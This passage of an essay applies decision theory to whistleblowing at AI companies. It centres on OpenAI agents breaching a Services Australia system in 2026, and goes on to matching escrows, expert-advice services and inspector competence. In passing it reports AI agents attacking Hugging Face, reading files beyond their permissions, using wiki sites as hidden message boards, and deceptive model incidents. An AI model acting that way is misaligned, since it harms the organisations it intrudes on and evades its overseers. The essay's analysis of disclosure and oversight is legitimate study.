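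OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that followed the attack by OpenAI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

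The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not written.

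On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government kept the findings private. On 23 November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which gave the date of 12 August. No published account describes an employee who told anyone outside OpenAI before the company did. The rest of this example therefore tests the model on an imagined employee who knew in August.

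### What she would have known in August

The published record fixes some of the numbers the model needs. Others would have been guesses in August, and several still are.

| Input | Known | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| People able to disclose | The security team had written the breach down by 12 August | How many people had read the record |
| Quality of the evidence | The agent read files it had no permission to read, and the team found no sign that it had reached patient records | What else the review had found, and whether anyone had checked the team's conclusion |
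| Colleagues' willingness | Staff had raised security worries with executives | How likely any of them was to report this breach outside |
| The company's own plans | It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September | Whether, in August, it was going to write at all |
| Cost of a mistaken tip | Services Australia needed about four days to check OpenAI's email | Whether an early tip would have disrupted OpenAI's investigation |

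Suppose the employee was 75% confident that telling Services Australia immediately would do good, and that ten colleagues had read the same record and each reached an independent conclusion with a 75% chance of being right. Their silence should lower her confidence to 70% if each would act on a favourable conclusion only 5% of the time, and to 9% if each would act on one half the time.

An earlier incident suggests that 5% is closer to the true figure. In April 2023 OpenAI's leaders told the staff and the board that a hacker had broken into the company. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) reported that they told neither the public nor the FBI, because they judged that the breach posed no threat to national security. The press learned of it only in July 2024, from two people. The staff of a whole company had kept the secret for 15 months, so one team's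 silence for a few weeks in August 2026 was weak evidence that its members thought disclosure would be wrong.

Employees were more willing to complain inside the company. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two of them emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* report reprinted by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible. As at Facebook, internal complaints were the better guide, so the imagined employee should have asked whether anybody on the security team had pushed to warn Australia early.

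Any estimate of willingness made in August would also have needed revising within weeks. Around 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In a letter quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, they wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

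Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and that the company told him he was fired for his communications with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. If he was authorised to share what he shared, he was not a whistleblower in the sense used here, but OpenAI has not published enough to settle whether he was authorised. Whatever the true reason for his dismissal, colleagues who believe his account will be slower to talk to outsiders, so we can infer even less from their silence after October than we could in August.

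### What the company's delay should have told her

The value of a disclosure depends on what would happen without it. If OpenAI was about to write to Services Australia anyway, a tip would gain Australia only a few days. If OpenAI was never going to write, a tip might be the only way anyone there would find out. The employee could not tell which was true, but each day of silence from the company gave her some evidence that it would not write.

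Suppose she began by thinking there was a 30% chance that OpenAI would never report the breach. Suppose also that a company which does intend to report takes m days on average, and is equally likely to do it on any day if it hasn't yet. After t days without a report, the chance that it never will is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7e^(−t/m)).

| Average time to report, if the company intends to | After 7 days | After 14 days | After 28 days |
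|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 46% | 63% | 88% |
| 30 days | 35% | 41% | 52% |
| 60 days | 33% | 35% | 41% |

If she expected an honest company to take about ten days to disclose, then on 9 September, four weeks after the record of 12 August, she should have been 88% sure that OpenAI would stay silent. The email reached Services Australia the next day. She would have reasoned soundly from a wrong assumption about how fast OpenAI moved.

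OpenAI's record could have warned her. In mid-September the company published six incidents in which its models had misbehaved. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so the public waited between about five and sixteen weeks. Someone who knew in August that the discoveries from May were still unpublished should have used one of the lower rows of the table. On those rows, four weeks of delay is only modest evidence that the company meant to hide the breach. (Publishing an incident is not the same as warning the victim, which ought to be quicker.)

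Nobody outside OpenAI can say, even now, when it would have written to Services Australia under less pressure. On 5 September it acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but only after a Reuters report, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'* (2026). It wrote to the agency five days later. The two events may be unrelated, but employers rarely make such decisions without outside pressure, so an employee who imagines what hers would do if left alone is imagining an unusual case.

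The delay also both strengthened and weakened her case for disclosure. The longer OpenAI waited, the more reason she had to think it would never report, but the less her tip would achieve if it did intend to. A tip on 12 August would have reached Services Australia 29 days early, and a tip on 9 September one day early. An employee who waits until she is certain of a cover-up may be disclosing something the company is about to announce.

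She did not need to be certain to make the mildest form of disclosure. The inbox that OpenAI eventually used was open to the public, so she could have sent much the same message herself in August. If she had been wrong about the weakness, a few security analysts would have spent a few days finding out. A leak to a newspaper, by contrast, could have drawn attention to an unlocked government server before anyone fixed it. By November the government was calling the breach minor for privacy, so there was no great public harm that only a front-page story could have prevented.

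On these assumptions, the curse gave her little reason not to send the tip. Her colleagues' silence barely lowered her confidence, and a mistaken tip would have done little harm. Her best reason to wait was that the investigators might know something she didn't. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and an early tip about one incident could have complicated a larger effort. Still, Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned it is better to inform people "even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reported that OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours. Kwon had good reason to sound contrite by then, but the quicker warning suggests that four weeks of fact-finding had been unnecessary.

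### When colleagues make the same mistakes

The example above assumes that the ten colleagues reach independent conclusions, which is probably too generous for people at one AI company. They have often trained in the same few fields and passed the same interviews. Most hold equity, so they share a reason to want the company to avoid scandal. They also read the same documents. OpenAI kept much of its code in one shared store, and staff could access some of its research material on GitHub and Slack, according to sources quoted by Reuters and cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). OpenAI says it protects its most sensitive projects separately.

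People who disagree with a company also tend to leave it. Kokotajlo wrote that colleagues began resigning when they realised OpenAI would not move towards safety research as he had hoped. After each departure, those who stay are likely to hold more similar views.

The table uses the five people of the original model, with correlations between their errors from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), and also shows the result of a majority vote among them.

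| Correlation between any two people's errors | Harmful disclosure happens (V\* = −1) | Good disclosure never happens (V\* = +1) | Majority of the five is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Harmful disclosures become rarer as the correlation rises, but the group also becomes more likely to miss a beneficial one. At full correlation, if one person wrongly stays silent, everyone does, and a vote is no better than a single opinion.

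A rough way to see how much colleagues' agreement is worth is to count the independent opinions that would be equally accurate on average. If n people's errors all have correlation ρ with each other, that number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five people whose judgments have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7 independent people. A thousand people at the same correlation count as about two, so hiring another thousand would add almost nothing.

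Suppose the ten colleagues of the employee in August had judged independently, and each had a 50% chance of speaking if they agreed with her. Their silence should then have cut her confidence to 9%. If they had all relied on one summary by the security team while she used other evidence, their silence should have cut it only to 50%, as would the silence of one colleague who was sure to speak if he agreed with her. If she had relied on the summary too, she should also have worried that it was wrong. The team reported no sign that the agent had reached patient records. A dozen people could have repeated this without checking the logs, and anyone who did check them would have had information the others lacked.

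### Evidence of an event and opinions about risk

Kokotajlo revealed a fact about the exit papers that outsiders could learn only from somebody who had read them. He also said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would "behave responsibly" in trying to build AI that is generally smarter than people. That was an opinion, and much of the basis for it was public. The same is true of Balesni's statement, written while he was still at OpenAI, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three prominent AI researchers, endorsed the Right to Warn letter though none of them was an employee of the companies it concerned.

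The letter's signers argued that insiders know more about risk because AI companies hold a great deal of unpublished information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. This is surely true, but a listener should count only the part of an insider's evidence that she doesn't already have. Suppose public research alone would lead a careful reader to put the chance of a catastrophe at 8%, and an insider who started from the same research puts it at 10%. The insider's private evidence has multiplied the odds by about 1.3. By contrast, an Australian official who had no idea that the Medicare breach had happened could become nearly certain of it after seeing the record.

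An employee may be alarmed by a particular unpublished result, such as a test in which a model defeated its safeguards. That result is private evidence, and the case for disclosing it can be strong. But if her alarm comes from years of reading papers and talking to colleagues, she can say what she thinks without disclosing anything, and other people can answer her. The unilateralist's curse applies much less to a public argument, because one person's opinion doesn't settle the matter for everyone else, whereas a single leak does.

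Even so, an outsider who hears only from the most worried employee at a large laboratory may get a distorted picture of what the staff believe. Hearing from many employees helps. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to pace the development of AI. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang put the total at 1,386 signers and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading laboratories.

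If her guess is about right, those laboratories employ roughly 15,000 people. The most alarmed of them would be about four standard deviations above the average if their estimates of the danger differ only through independent errors, and that is too far for his estimate to be taken at face value. But if the 1,386 most alarmed people signed the letter, the least alarmed of them would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the average. A journalist who cites the letter is therefore not relying on one extreme case, as a journalist who quotes a single frightened engineer may be.

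The letter provides much less evidence than 1,386 independent opinions would. If the correlation between the signers' errors is only 0.1, their agreement is worth about ten independent opinions, and if it is 0.5, their agreement is worth two. The signers also chose to sign, so their number cannot be read as a poll. Some of the 90% who didn't sign will have disagreed, and others will have had no opinion or worried about their jobs. The signers' reasons are therefore a better guide than their number to whether AI development is too fast. By contrast, one person with the logs would be enough to establish whether an agent had broken into a particular server.

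### What the law protects

American law has mostly drawn a different line, between illegal conduct and everything else. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) call California's general whistleblower statute the most important protection for employees of the leading AI companies, but note that it covers only reports of lawbreaking. An employee fired for reporting that a model could plan devastating cyberattacks might have no remedy, because releasing such a model may not be illegal.

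The Medicare breach illustrates this difficulty. Australia's federal police said they had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* said the agent had broken no current law. An employee deciding in August whether to speak out was unlikely to be any more certain of the legal position than the police were in November.

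California narrowed the gap with SB 53, a law signed in September 2025. It protects staff who handle the most serious safety incidents when they report that a company has violated the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security, and by making contractual waivers of this protection unenforceable. The bill was still before Congress in 2026, according to AIWI.

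The federal bill would protect an employee who reports to the appropriate officials or inside her company, but not one who leaks to the press, and probably not one who reports highly speculative fears. These limits broadly match the distinction between events and opinions, and they favour disclosures that do least harm if the discloser is mistaken. Probably neither American measure would have covered a tip about a minor breach sent to a foreign government's inbox.

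A 2019 EU directive protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in one of the areas it covers, and the EU's AI Act extends this protection to workers who report breaches of the Act. They may report inside the company or go directly to an authority. If they go public, the directive protects them only under stricter conditions, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. A worker who has only a general fear about where AI is heading has no breach to report.

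The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The article reported that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying victims was at their own discretion. In September OpenAI set deadlines for itself. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, any employee can now flag an incident, and OpenAI promises to publish within six working days if it is ready for disclosure, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases may take longer, especially when they involve third parties, so a breach like the one in Australia might have no deadline.

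A firm deadline for companies to report breaches would help potential whistleblowers even if the law gave them no new protection. Suppose that 95% of companies that intend to report a breach do so on time. An employee who initially thought there was a 30% chance that her company would never report should be about 90% sure of it if the deadline passes without a report. In August 2026 there was no deadline, so she would have had to guess how long an honest company takes to report.

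## Matching systems and outside advisers: testing a judgment before disclosing

An OpenAI employee who knew of the Medicare breach in August 2026 would have judged it better after hearing what a few informed people thought. But asking them could have exposed her or itself disclosed the breach. A matching system is meant to solve this by holding a whistleblower's report until somebody else files one about the same matter. Advice services put her question to outside experts without showing them her evidence.

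### Holding a report until somebody agrees

Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed matching in a 2012 law review article, *Information Escrows*. An escrow agent is a neutral party who holds something and releases it only under conditions the depositor has accepted. In their scheme, a person who has been sexually harassed deposits a complaint, and the agent forwards it only if someone else deposits one about the same person.

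The non-profit Callisto built a system of this kind for reporting sexual assault on American campuses. A student writes a dated account of what happened, which she can keep to herself. To look for a match, she also enters an identifier for the person she accuses, such as the address of his social media profile. In the first version, the college received both reports once a second student named the same person. Later, Callisto had a counsellor with legal training contact the two students separately, so that each could hear her options before deciding whether to report.

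The escrow system is meant for people who would speak second but are afraid to speak first. It lets each of them promise to speak if somebody else does. Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, waited many months to disclose his evidence because he hoped other worried colleagues would step forward, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem among the women who accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Few spoke for decades, but dozens came forward after the *New York Times* reported in 2017 that he had paid off at least eight women.

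Callisto's designers had a different problem in mind, but matching also works against the unilateralist's curse, because one person's error can't cause a disclosure if two people must agree to it.

### The two-of-five rule

Take the five people of the original model, and suppose that an escrow releases their evidence when any two of them have deposited it. A harmful disclosure (V\* = −1) happens unless at most one person wrongly favours it. With p = 0.159 as the chance that one person does, the probability of release is

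1 − (1 − p)^5 − 5p(1 − p)^4 = 18%,

compared with 58% if any one of them can disclose alone. The rule costs very little, because a good disclosure (V\* = +1) still comes out 99.7% of the time.

| People with the evidence | Harmful disclosure: one is enough | Harmful disclosure: two must agree | Good disclosure missed: one is enough | Good disclosure missed: two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0% | 16% | 100% |
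| 2 | 29% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 29% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 18% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 82% | 49% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | 97% | 85% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

In a group of 20, two people will often make the same mistake independently, so the escrow should require more than two people to agree. Requiring seven of the 20 would cut harmful disclosures to about 3% and still miss almost no good ones. But the designer has to choose the number in advance, usually without knowing how many people have seen the evidence.

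Shared errors make a match less reassuring. If the errors of any two of the five people have a correlation of 0.5, the two-person rule lets through 21% of harmful disclosures and misses 5% of good ones. That 21% is still much lower than the 41% that get through when one person is enough.

In the table, everybody who favours disclosure acts on it. Suppose instead that only 20% of people would dare to disclose alone. The group of five then misses a good disclosure 40% of the time and makes a harmful one 15% of the time. If an escrow is less frightening and 60% would use it, the group misses 18% of good disclosures and makes 7% of harmful ones. But if still only 20% would use it, the group misses 80% of good disclosures. In this example, the share willing to act has to rise from 20% to about 43% before the group misses no more good disclosures with the escrow than without it.

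### When nobody else has the evidence

The escrow never releases evidence that only one person holds, so it is useless to someone whose evidence is truly private. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues reviewed whistleblowing cases published by Public Concern at Work, a British charity, and found that in most of them only a few people had known about the wrongdoing, and sometimes only one. Matching helps most where many people share the evidence, which is also where the curse is strongest.

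Such a person could also draw the wrong conclusion from an empty escrow. Suppose an employee is 75% confident of some wrongdoing and deposits a report. Four colleagues have the same evidence. If the wrongdoing is real, each has a 10% chance of using the escrow, and otherwise none of them would use it. Even if she is right, she will find no match 66% of the time, so finding none should lower her confidence only from 75% to 66%. A new escrow that few people have heard of will usually be empty, so she needs to be free to withdraw her report and take it elsewhere.

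Reports based on private evidence can still match if several people hold different pieces of it. In the earlier example of an honest company with 20 teams, there was a 64% chance that at least one team would find harmless records that looked like fraud, but only a 26% chance that two or more would. If the fraud were real and each team had a 50% chance of seeing signs of it, at least two teams would almost certainly see them. An escrow that required two reports would therefore remove more than half of the false alarms while missing very few real frauds, provided that the teams used it and that it could identify reports about the same fraud.

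That last condition is harder to meet in a company than on a campus. Two students match if they name the same man, but two engineers may describe the same faulty test in different words, and two others may both write "safety" about unrelated problems. A person would probably have to read the reports to match them, and the employee would have to trust that person with her employer's secrets. Psst, a non-profit for people in technology and government, takes such deposits and gives legal help. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, notes in its profile of Psst that the digital "Safe" does not accept document dumps, so the depositor has to select and describe what matters.

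### How many reports make a claim credible

An inspector who receives two matching reports still has to decide whether to believe them. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a company is hiding a danger, and that five employees would know about it. Each would report a real danger 20% of the time and mistakenly report a nonexistent one 2% of the time. Each report then multiplies the odds of a danger by ten, and each employee's silence multiplies them by 0.82.

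One report from the five employees should raise the inspector's confidence that the danger is real to 19%, two to 74% and three to 97%. But if 100 employees would know, she should expect about two reports from mistakes alone, and she would need ten before the danger became more likely than not. No fixed number of reports is enough in every case, because she also has to account for the people who could have reported and did not.

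She treats the reports as independent in her calculation. An escrow helps keep them independent, since neither person sees the other's account before writing her own. But two friends who have discussed their suspicions for months may provide little more evidence than one of them would.

Economists have built models in which people also consider what others will do before reporting. *Persuasion in Evidentiary Mechanisms* (Kapon, 2023) describes two members of a cartel who each hope the other will keep quiet, but who would each rather inform if the other is going to. It can therefore be stable for both to inform or for neither to. A regulator can get both to inform by privately showing one member enough of its own evidence that informing is his best choice whatever his partner does. His partner expects this and informs too. In some versions of the model, both inform if the regulator is likely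 enough to convict them without their help, and otherwise neither does.

The cartel members in the model want to save themselves, so it applies only loosely to people who care about the common good. But it gives the inspector a reason to be cautious about relying on the number of people who come forward. If two people come forward because each heard that an investigation was going well, their decisions to speak are not independent judgments of the facts, although the documents they bring may still be excellent.

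Kapon also cites work on accusations of crime. In a 2020 model of sexual misconduct allegations by Frances Lee and Wing Suen, a genuine victim of a repeat offender can expect other victims to support her, while somebody who invents a charge cannot. An honest accuser therefore has more reason to speak, which makes even the first accusation somewhat credible. Pei and Strulovici (2021) consider accusers who may have a reason to lie and who face retaliation if the accused escapes conviction. Such an accuser has to consider whether anyone will back her up as well as what she saw, so her silence may be better evidence about her prospects of support than about the accused's innocence.

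### Asking an expert without showing the evidence

Karl Koch, who co-founded AIWI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* that roughly half of the AI employees who answered its survey had little confidence in their ability to assess risks. AIWI recruited them partly through its own network, so they may not be typical. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had been in a similar position when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and thought the safety testing inadequate. He consulted friends in the AI safety community, then went to OpenAI's board, and the company dropped him from the testing programme.

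In December 2024 AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched Third Opinion, a free service for people in this situation. Koch said in the announcement (OAISIS, 2024) that without a safe way to ask an outside expert, such people are "left wondering if their concerns are warranted".

AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes how an employee can put a question to outside experts. She writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify her or her company. She submits it through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, and receives a code for logging back in. AIWI's staff help her improve the question, if necessary on an anonymous call, and together they choose experts who have no significant ties to her employer. The experts agree to confidentiality terms before they see the question. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions, and deletes the conversation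 after 21 days without activity.

AIWI illustrates this with an imaginary employee, Tom, whose lab does not publish its tests of what its models can do. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" The staff help him turn this into questions about when labs should publish such tests and what other labs have done publicly. He suggests two researchers, and AIWI adds a third. *Launching Third Opinion* gives a sample question based on the OpenAI exit agreements: which non-disparagement terms are standard in Silicon Valley, and which would be unacceptable or illegal? A lawyer could answer that without learning that the company was OpenAI.

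AIWI's description of the service includes no usage figures. The Signals Network, a larger organisation, received 556 requests in 2025 and directly supported 79 whistleblowers, according to its *2025* (2026), but these figures cover every sector. Figures for AI staff alone would also be hard to interpret. Koch estimated that only a few thousand people in the world are in a position to notice the gravest problems with AI, and Labenz remarked that nobody will call if everything goes well.

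### What an adviser can judge

An adviser of this kind can judge whether a practice would be alarming if it were real, but not whether it is real. Suppose an employee is 95% sure of her facts and thinks there is a 60% chance that they are serious enough to disclose if true. Her confidence that V\* is positive is then 57%. If an expert who is right 80% of the time on the second question tells her that the matter is serious enough, her confidence should rise to 81%. If he tells her that it is not, her confidence should fall to 26%. But if she were only 50% sure of the facts, his agreement would raise her confidence only from 30% to 43%.

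The adviser also relies on the potential whistleblower's description. If she leaves out a safeguard she has never heard of, he will assume there isn't one, and so will every other expert given the same description. Asking ten experts can correct mistakes about the field's standards, but not the omission. Lemoine could have gotten many philosophers to agree on how to treat a machine that sincerely reported having feelings, but they would have been taking his word that LaMDA was such a machine.

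AIWI asks users to make their questions as specific as possible, but also to imagine a knowledgeable teammate reading them and trying to guess who wrote them. These two requests conflict when the evidence is private. Hundreds of people could have asked about OpenAI's exit terms, but if only three people know that a model has defeated a particular safeguard, a question detailed enough to be useful may reveal that one of them wrote it. Like matching, this kind of outside advice therefore works best for people whose colleagues know much the same things they do.

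Time may also be short, since the service says that gathering answers can take several weeks. In the Medicare case, an expert could have told the employee that a company ought to warn a server's owner promptly, but by the time she heard this, OpenAI might have been about to send its email.

Deciding whether a concern is justified is also different from deciding whether to disclose it. Third Opinion offers only to help users decide whether what they have seen is cause for concern, and it tells its experts never to advise anyone to break a contract. An employee who learns that the concern is justified could raise it at the next team meeting, roughly as Tom does, and must still work out what a leak would accomplish.

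More recent arrangements partly address this. AIWI says in *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* that it can refer an employee who is still worried to an organisation whose conversations with her are legally privileged, meaning that the law generally protects their confidentiality. She can show her evidence there, and where the law permits, AIWI will also introduce the experts to that organisation, so someone with technical knowledge could eventually judge the facts as well as the standard. This is probably the closest that someone who alone holds private evidence can get to a second opinion on it without disclosing it to anyone who would act.

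The employee will still learn little if she chooses advisers who are bound to agree with her. Third Opinion lets users nominate experts, which is sensible because users often know their field best, but she would learn more by nominating at least one person she expects to disagree. *Launching Third Opinion* also mentions an optional Delphi round, in which experts usually answer separately first and then revise their answers after seeing the others'. The first answers matter most because they show how much the experts agreed before they could influence each other.

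### When a report only starts an inquiry

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), a researcher at Oxford, accepts the curse in theory but doubts that it matters everywhere. He gives the example of a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Many rivals are running similar searches, so the one who goes ahead is probably too hopeful. He should almost certainly go ahead anyway, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to find dangers. Armstrong argues that markets, courts and universities also tolerate overconfident individuals because other people can test what they propose.

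A confidential report to a competent inspector is a first step of this kind. Suppose that acting on a true report does 10 units of good, acting on a false one does 10 units of harm, and an inquiry costs 1 unit whatever it finds. Let t be the chance that the inspector confirms a true report and f the chance that she wrongly confirms a false one. The report is worth making if the employee's confidence that it is true exceeds

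(1 + 10f) / (10t + 10f).

| What happens to the report | True reports confirmed | False reports confirmed | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper publishes it without checking | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A competent inspector investigates | 80% | 5% | 18% |
| An inspector cannot tell true from false | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| A captured inspector protects the company | 15% | 0% | 67% |
| A competent inspector investigates, but the report itself does 4 units of harm | 80% | 5% | 53% |

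(The newspaper row has no inquiry and so no cost for one. In the last row, the 4 units replace the usual cost of 1.)

With a competent inspector, the employee can reasonably report something she thinks is probably false. The inspector makes just as large a difference for a group. If five people each decide alone and V\* = −1, at least one of them will send a mistaken report 58% of the time. But if this leads to a single inquiry that wrongly confirms 5% of false reports, the mistake has its full effect only about 3% of the time. The drawback is that the group loses the 20% of true reports that the inspector fails to confirm.

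The Theranos complaint was close to this ideal, since the agency that received it could enter the laboratory and read the records.

### When the later check fails

The other rows of the table show how much Armstrong's argument depends on the checker. Public Concern at Work usually advised people to find the right authority rather than a journalist, but Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues give two British examples where authorities took years to stop the harm. Banks mis-sold payment protection insurance on a huge scale before regulators intervened. An incompetent surgeon performed unnecessary and damaging breast operations on more than 1,000 patients over 14 years.

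An honest inspector may still not understand the problem. Everyone who answered AIWI's survey doubted that the government would understand or act on a concern about AI. In late 2025 the EU opened a secure channel for reports under its AI Act, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, but a secure channel does not ensure that the people receiving a report can evaluate it. An employee who doubts the inspector's competence might ask an outside expert to help her write a report that a non-specialist can check.

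Channels inside a company are often at risk of capture. Transformer pointed out in December 2025 that reports under OpenAI's whistleblowing policy went through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. A month later, The Information, as quoted by AIWI, reported that a revised policy had put the compliance team in charge. That is an improvement, but the compliance team also works for OpenAI. A rejection from either team is about as informative as the conflicted refusals in the Challenger case. The team that receives a report may also alert the people under suspicion, so reporting internally can do harm even when it achieves nothing.

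Sometimes a report does damage before anybody can check it. A scientist who sends the recipe for an airborne virus to a poorly secured government inbox creates a new risk, even if the official who reads it is highly competent. She can often avoid this by describing the danger and offering to show the details in person. The damage from a public accusation against a named colleague is harder to repair, because if an inquiry clears him, the news will not reach everybody who read the accusation.

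Armstrong lists three areas where people should take the curse seriously: small risks of extreme disaster, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies. He expected future AI to belong to all three. In such areas there may be no later chance to catch a mistake, so people need to be more careful about acting on their own optimism.

Weak regulation makes both disclosure and silence riskier for a whistleblower, because a competent regulator could have checked both her claim and her employer. Armstrong's example of poor regulation is lead in petrol, which companies introduced in the 1920s, when governments were badly equipped to control pollution. A chemist who suspected then that the product was poisoning people would have had no competent agency to tell. Nobody would have been well placed to correct her if she had gone to a newspaper and been wrong, or to correct the company if she had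 been right and stayed silent, and petrol went on containing lead for decades.
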